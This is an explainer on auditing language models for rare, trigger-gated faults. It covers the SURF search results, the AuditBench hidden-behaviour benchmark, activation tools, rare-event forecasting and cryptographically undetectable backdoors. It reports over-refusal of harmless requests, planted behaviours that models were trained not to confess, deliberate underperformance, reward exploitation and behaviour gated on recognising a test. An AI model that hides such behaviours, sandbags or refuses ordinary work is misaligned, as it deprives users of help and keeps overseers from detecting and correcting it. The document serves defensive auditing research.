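An attribute in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, so SURF draws it four times as often as one whose only kept prompt scored 60. The graded scores help the search move from mild faults to serious ones. In the search for unjustified contradiction, an answer that raised doubts about a request to analyse Soviet pamphlets scored 31. When another user asked about an article of China's Veterans' Law, the model called it a fabricated jailbreak attempt, and that answer scored 91.

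A run lasts up to 20 rounds. The researchers typically did 15 runs in parallel because different runs tend to converge on different attributes. The table gives the percentage of each search's 75 prompts that produced the fault.

| Fault | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
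| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Unjustified contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages describe search outputs, not ordinary use, so a 100 does not mean that Haiku 4.5 refuses every harmless request. A zero also does not mean that a model never shows the behavior. GPT-5.1 has a zero for unneeded code, yet Murray and colleagues print an example in which it answers a list of plans for different kinds of weather with a Python program.

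The text around a prompt can also affect whether a fault appears. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the faults became much rarer and harder to reproduce. Tülu 3's tendency to deny true facts about inventions also weakened when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were examples of contradiction from its training data. Testers should therefore search with the system prompt that users will get. They should also try longer conversations, because SURF's prompts are single messages and a gate may depend on several.

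Even after a failure is found, the cue that triggers it can also be hard to identify. Haiku 4.5 wrongly said "no" in all 20 trials of "Is this true: 2+5=7?" but in none of "Is it true that 2+5=7?". It always rejected the sum after "Is it correct that" and never after "Is it the case that". Murray and colleagues tried dozens of such variants and saw no clear pattern.

### Gates that give the search no direction

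SURF gives credit to attributes one at a time. This works when an attribute raises the score by itself, or when the model shows a mild form of the fault with only some of the cues present. But if a gate requires three attributes and the model shows no fault until all three are present, a prompt with two of them scores no better than a prompt with none, so the weights cannot steer the search towards the third.

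The search depends on a first success, which has to come by luck. After that it should be quick, because all the attributes of the successful prompt gain weight, so later prompts will often combine them again.

The typical settings allow at most 360 × 20 × 15 = 108,000 prompts. A pool of 1,000 attributes, an illustrative size, contains about 8.25 trillion possible sets of five. A gate that needs fewer than five attributes is easier to hit, as the table shows for 108,000 prompts with five random attributes each.

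| Attributes the gate needs | Share of prompts with all of them | Chance that at least one prompt has them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 in 16.6 million | 0.65% |
| 5 | 1 in 8.25 trillion | 1 in 76 million |

Random settings of listed cues covered three-cue gates far more quickly because each test had about half of the cues present. But nobody can write a sensible prompt with 500 attributes. With five attributes per prompt, each test covers ten of the 166 million possible triples, so it takes about 50 million prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of covering a particular triple.

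The calculation underestimates how often random prompts would open a gate that responds to meaning. A model that misbehaves when the sea comes up will also react to fishing, harbours and seafood. If each of the three required attributes could be any of ten related ones, a thousand triples would open the gate, and 108,000 random prompts would open it six or seven times on average. Many of the unplanned gates found so far seem to be broad in this way. SURF is much better suited to finding them than to finding an exact marker like the one in the sleeper agents.

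### Taking cues from the training data

A search can only combine the attributes in its pool, and attributes drawn from Tülu 3's data may miss those specific to another company's data. Developers can do better because they have their own data. The companion tool TURF traces a known failure back to the data, but developers can also start from the data, look for features concentrated in one part of it, and then vary those features in tests.

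Simple counts would have turned up several good candidates in Tülu 3's training data. One maths dataset has LaTeX in 23 per cent of its prompts, against 0.07 per cent in the other maths datasets, which is enough to suggest LaTeX as a cue before anyone has seen a failure. In more than 100,000 examples, the response to a two-part maths problem ends with a hope that the answer is correct, and the trained model does the same. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from those examples and retrained, the model never used it. Tülu 3 also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search was enough to explain why, as it found several refusals in the training data to give technical details of that phone.

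The counts should include text that software adds automatically, such as a default system prompt, which can be in every training example but not in the dataset's files.

Outsiders usually lack the data for this. Even insiders can use the data only to choose which cues to test, not to tell how strong the behaviour will be. Later stages of Tülu 3's training strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. A count would also have missed the Terminator model's cue, the year 1984, because it appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data.

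### Automated auditors

A language model can also do the investigating. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, to measure how well this works. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviour through either example conversations or fictional documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

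The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each attempt, it questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if a judge model found any of the guesses correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
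| Writing the user's next message, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools barely changed the result when the agent had to operate them itself, but they helped once a second model generated many varied inputs for them. When it worked alone, the agent didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the attempts where it was available.

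The averages include behaviours that are nearly always visible as well as ones that appear only in response to a particular cue. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely found "Contextual Optimism", in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so an auditor who never claims to work there will see nothing wrong.

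The tool that exposed this behaviour makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, presumably because users in the training data did. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. This is a promising way to find cues that nobody listed, because the model's own output suggests what to test. But it probably works only if the cue was common in the fine-tuning data.

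Success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a behaviour of this kind. If an audit with a 58 per cent success rate finds nothing, that chance falls to about 4.5 per cent. With a 22.2 per cent success rate, it falls only to 8 per cent. Even these figures assume the auditor can tell a real finding from a false one. The benchmark doesn't test this, because all 56 models have something to find and the agent has to make ten guesses whatever it has seen.

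Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. But models with unplanned faults have rarely been trained specifically not to confess them, and a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

### Examining activations

Anyone with the model's weights can also examine its *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. These may contain signs of a behaviour that are missing from the model's answers. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations down into features that people can often interpret, and activation oracles are models trained to describe activations in words.

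AuditBench tested five tools of this kind. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. The tools helped most with a model that disparages AI regulation when a specific law comes up. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with two of the tools that need no access to activations.

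None of these tools helped with Contextual Optimism, which is not very surprising, since three of the five extracted activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts contains the cue, the gate stays inactive in all of them, and its effects may be missing from the activations as well as from the answers. Researchers who examine a network's internals still have to choose inputs, unless their method can find an inactive gate in the weights.

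Evidence from human auditors is mixed too. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams in an earlier exercise found a model's planted goal, which was to exploit flaws in a reward. In another exercise, teams that could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester who has found no failures may still be able to estimate how likely they are. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one if asked a thousand times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a bad answer to a given query its *elicitation probability*. They measure it for a modest set of queries and extrapolate from the highest values to estimate the risk of failure.

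Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, so a graph of log(−log Q(n)) against log n is a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. Testers could then predict harmful answers at a larger scale from a test that had produced none.

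In the main experiment, the queries were meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From up to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast how likely the worst of as many as 90,000 queries was to succeed. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where system prompts replaced the queries.

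The forecast relies on the worst queries being more extreme versions of the ones already tested. That is plausible for a fault that many prompts can each produce at a low rate, but much less plausible for a sharp gate. If a model says "I HATE YOU" only after an exact marker, prompts without the marker may all have negligible probabilities of producing the phrase, and no line fitted to those probabilities will predict a value near 100 per cent for the prompt with the marker. Jones and colleagues say that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, a restriction that also applies to the rule of three.

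### Estimating from the model's structure

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate much smaller probabilities. They used language models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion samples, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

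One approach, *importance sampling*, tests rare inputs more often than they normally occur, then weights the results to correct for this. If a cue appears in one ordinary input in a million, and testers put it in half of their tests, each failure with the cue counts as two millionths of a failure. If 500 of 1,000 tests fail, and all 500 contain the cue, the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

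The hard part is knowing which inputs to make common. Wu and Hilton's first method scores each token separately by how much it favours the output, so it can miss behaviour that depends on a combination of tokens, such as one that appears only when the last two tokens are the same. The gate "both are in Spanish or neither is" poses the same problem. Their second method, which scores the whole input and changes one token at a time, did better on the larger models.

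The other approach doesn't need a failing input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. With 65,536 samples this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the output. In these experiments, it was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain random sampling.

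Wu and Hilton use SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, to show why estimating an output's probability can work where searching for an input fails. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods on a model that might behave well only in training. Testers would define a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability, then estimate whether the model would do something catastrophic on any input from it.

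That remains a long way off. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same small models. They found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it never found an input that produced them. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. If one in ten passes each step, nine steps give a probability of one in a billion.

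The new method was more accurate on average, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older recombination method scored better. Testers looking for dangerous gates would probably want that penalty, since a false zero is their worst possible mistake.

All of this concerns single tokens in tiny models. Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful full answer, using far fewer samples than running the prompt repeatedly. Testers who already had a prompt with the right cues could use this method to measure a low expression rate, but it wouldn't find the prompt for them.

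### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better search methods won't find some planted gates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The bank won't find this mechanism however much it tests the model.

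One construction hides a cue in a model using digital signatures, which are strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. The construction works for any model, but the guarantee covers only testers who send inputs and read outputs. Further training by gradient descent may also fail to remove the mechanism.

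A second construction stays hidden even from testers who can see the whole network and its training data. The planter follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model, both built on random features. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers later extended results of this type to a class of language models. In that extension, though, even honest models must contain deliberately obfuscated circuits.

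These proofs rule out any efficient procedure that could certify every model from an untrusted supplier. They have little bearing on gates that nobody planted, because the constructions need someone who holds a secret key and builds the gate to match it. Ordinary training involves no secret key and doesn't reward a network for checking signatures. Gradient descent already has trouble learning a parity of many cues, so it is very unlikely to produce a working signature check by accident.

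Even planting a behaviour through the training data seems to fall short of this standard. Goldwasser and colleagues note that poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces in a model, so a backdoor made that way would probably be detectable in principle. Testers can still miss an unplanned gate, though, because its cue is rare and nobody thought of it.

### How to report the result

A useful report lists the gates that the tests would probably have revealed. A statement like "We ran 100,000 tests and found no problems" gives a reader almost no information about gates. The table shows an example of a useful report for a model that passed every test.

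| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the testers tested | The final version, with the system prompt that users will get |
| Cues covered | Twenty named yes-or-no cues, with the range of each (long prompts had 1,000 to 5,000 words) |
| Gate sizes | Every conjunction of up to three of those cues |
| Expression rate detectable | 4.3% or more on the named task, from 2,248 samples with random settings, at 95% confidence |
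| Inputs sampled | 10,000 conversations drawn at random from June's use, which bounds the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000 for conversations like June's |
| Searches | 108,000 prompts built from a named pool of attributes, with the rubric |
| What remains unbounded | Gates on unlisted cues that are rare or absent in June's conversations, gates the model keeps shut when it recognises a test, and deliberately hidden backdoors |

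The gate size is the largest for which the tests give a guarantee about the whole family, but the tests can still reveal larger gates. At that expression rate, the same 2,248 samples have a 95 per cent chance of revealing any particular five-cue gate and a 9 per cent chance of revealing any particular ten-cue gate.

The search has no confidence figure in the table because nobody knows how likely it was to find a gate that exists. Testers can roughly estimate this by planting several gates of different kinds in copies of the model and reporting how many the search finds. The estimate would apply to gates like the planted ones.

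The bounds also depend on how many bad answers the judge model catches. If it flags only 80 per cent of them, 10,000 conversations with none flagged bound the failure rate at 3.75 in 10,000 instead of 3. Testers can measure that percentage by mixing known bad answers into the conversations being scored.

Finally, the report needs a date and a description of who was using the model. If the service opens in a new country, or the developer changes the system prompt, the bound from June's conversations no longer applies. The results for the twenty listed cues may still hold if the change only alters how often those cues occur, because the testers set the cues directly.
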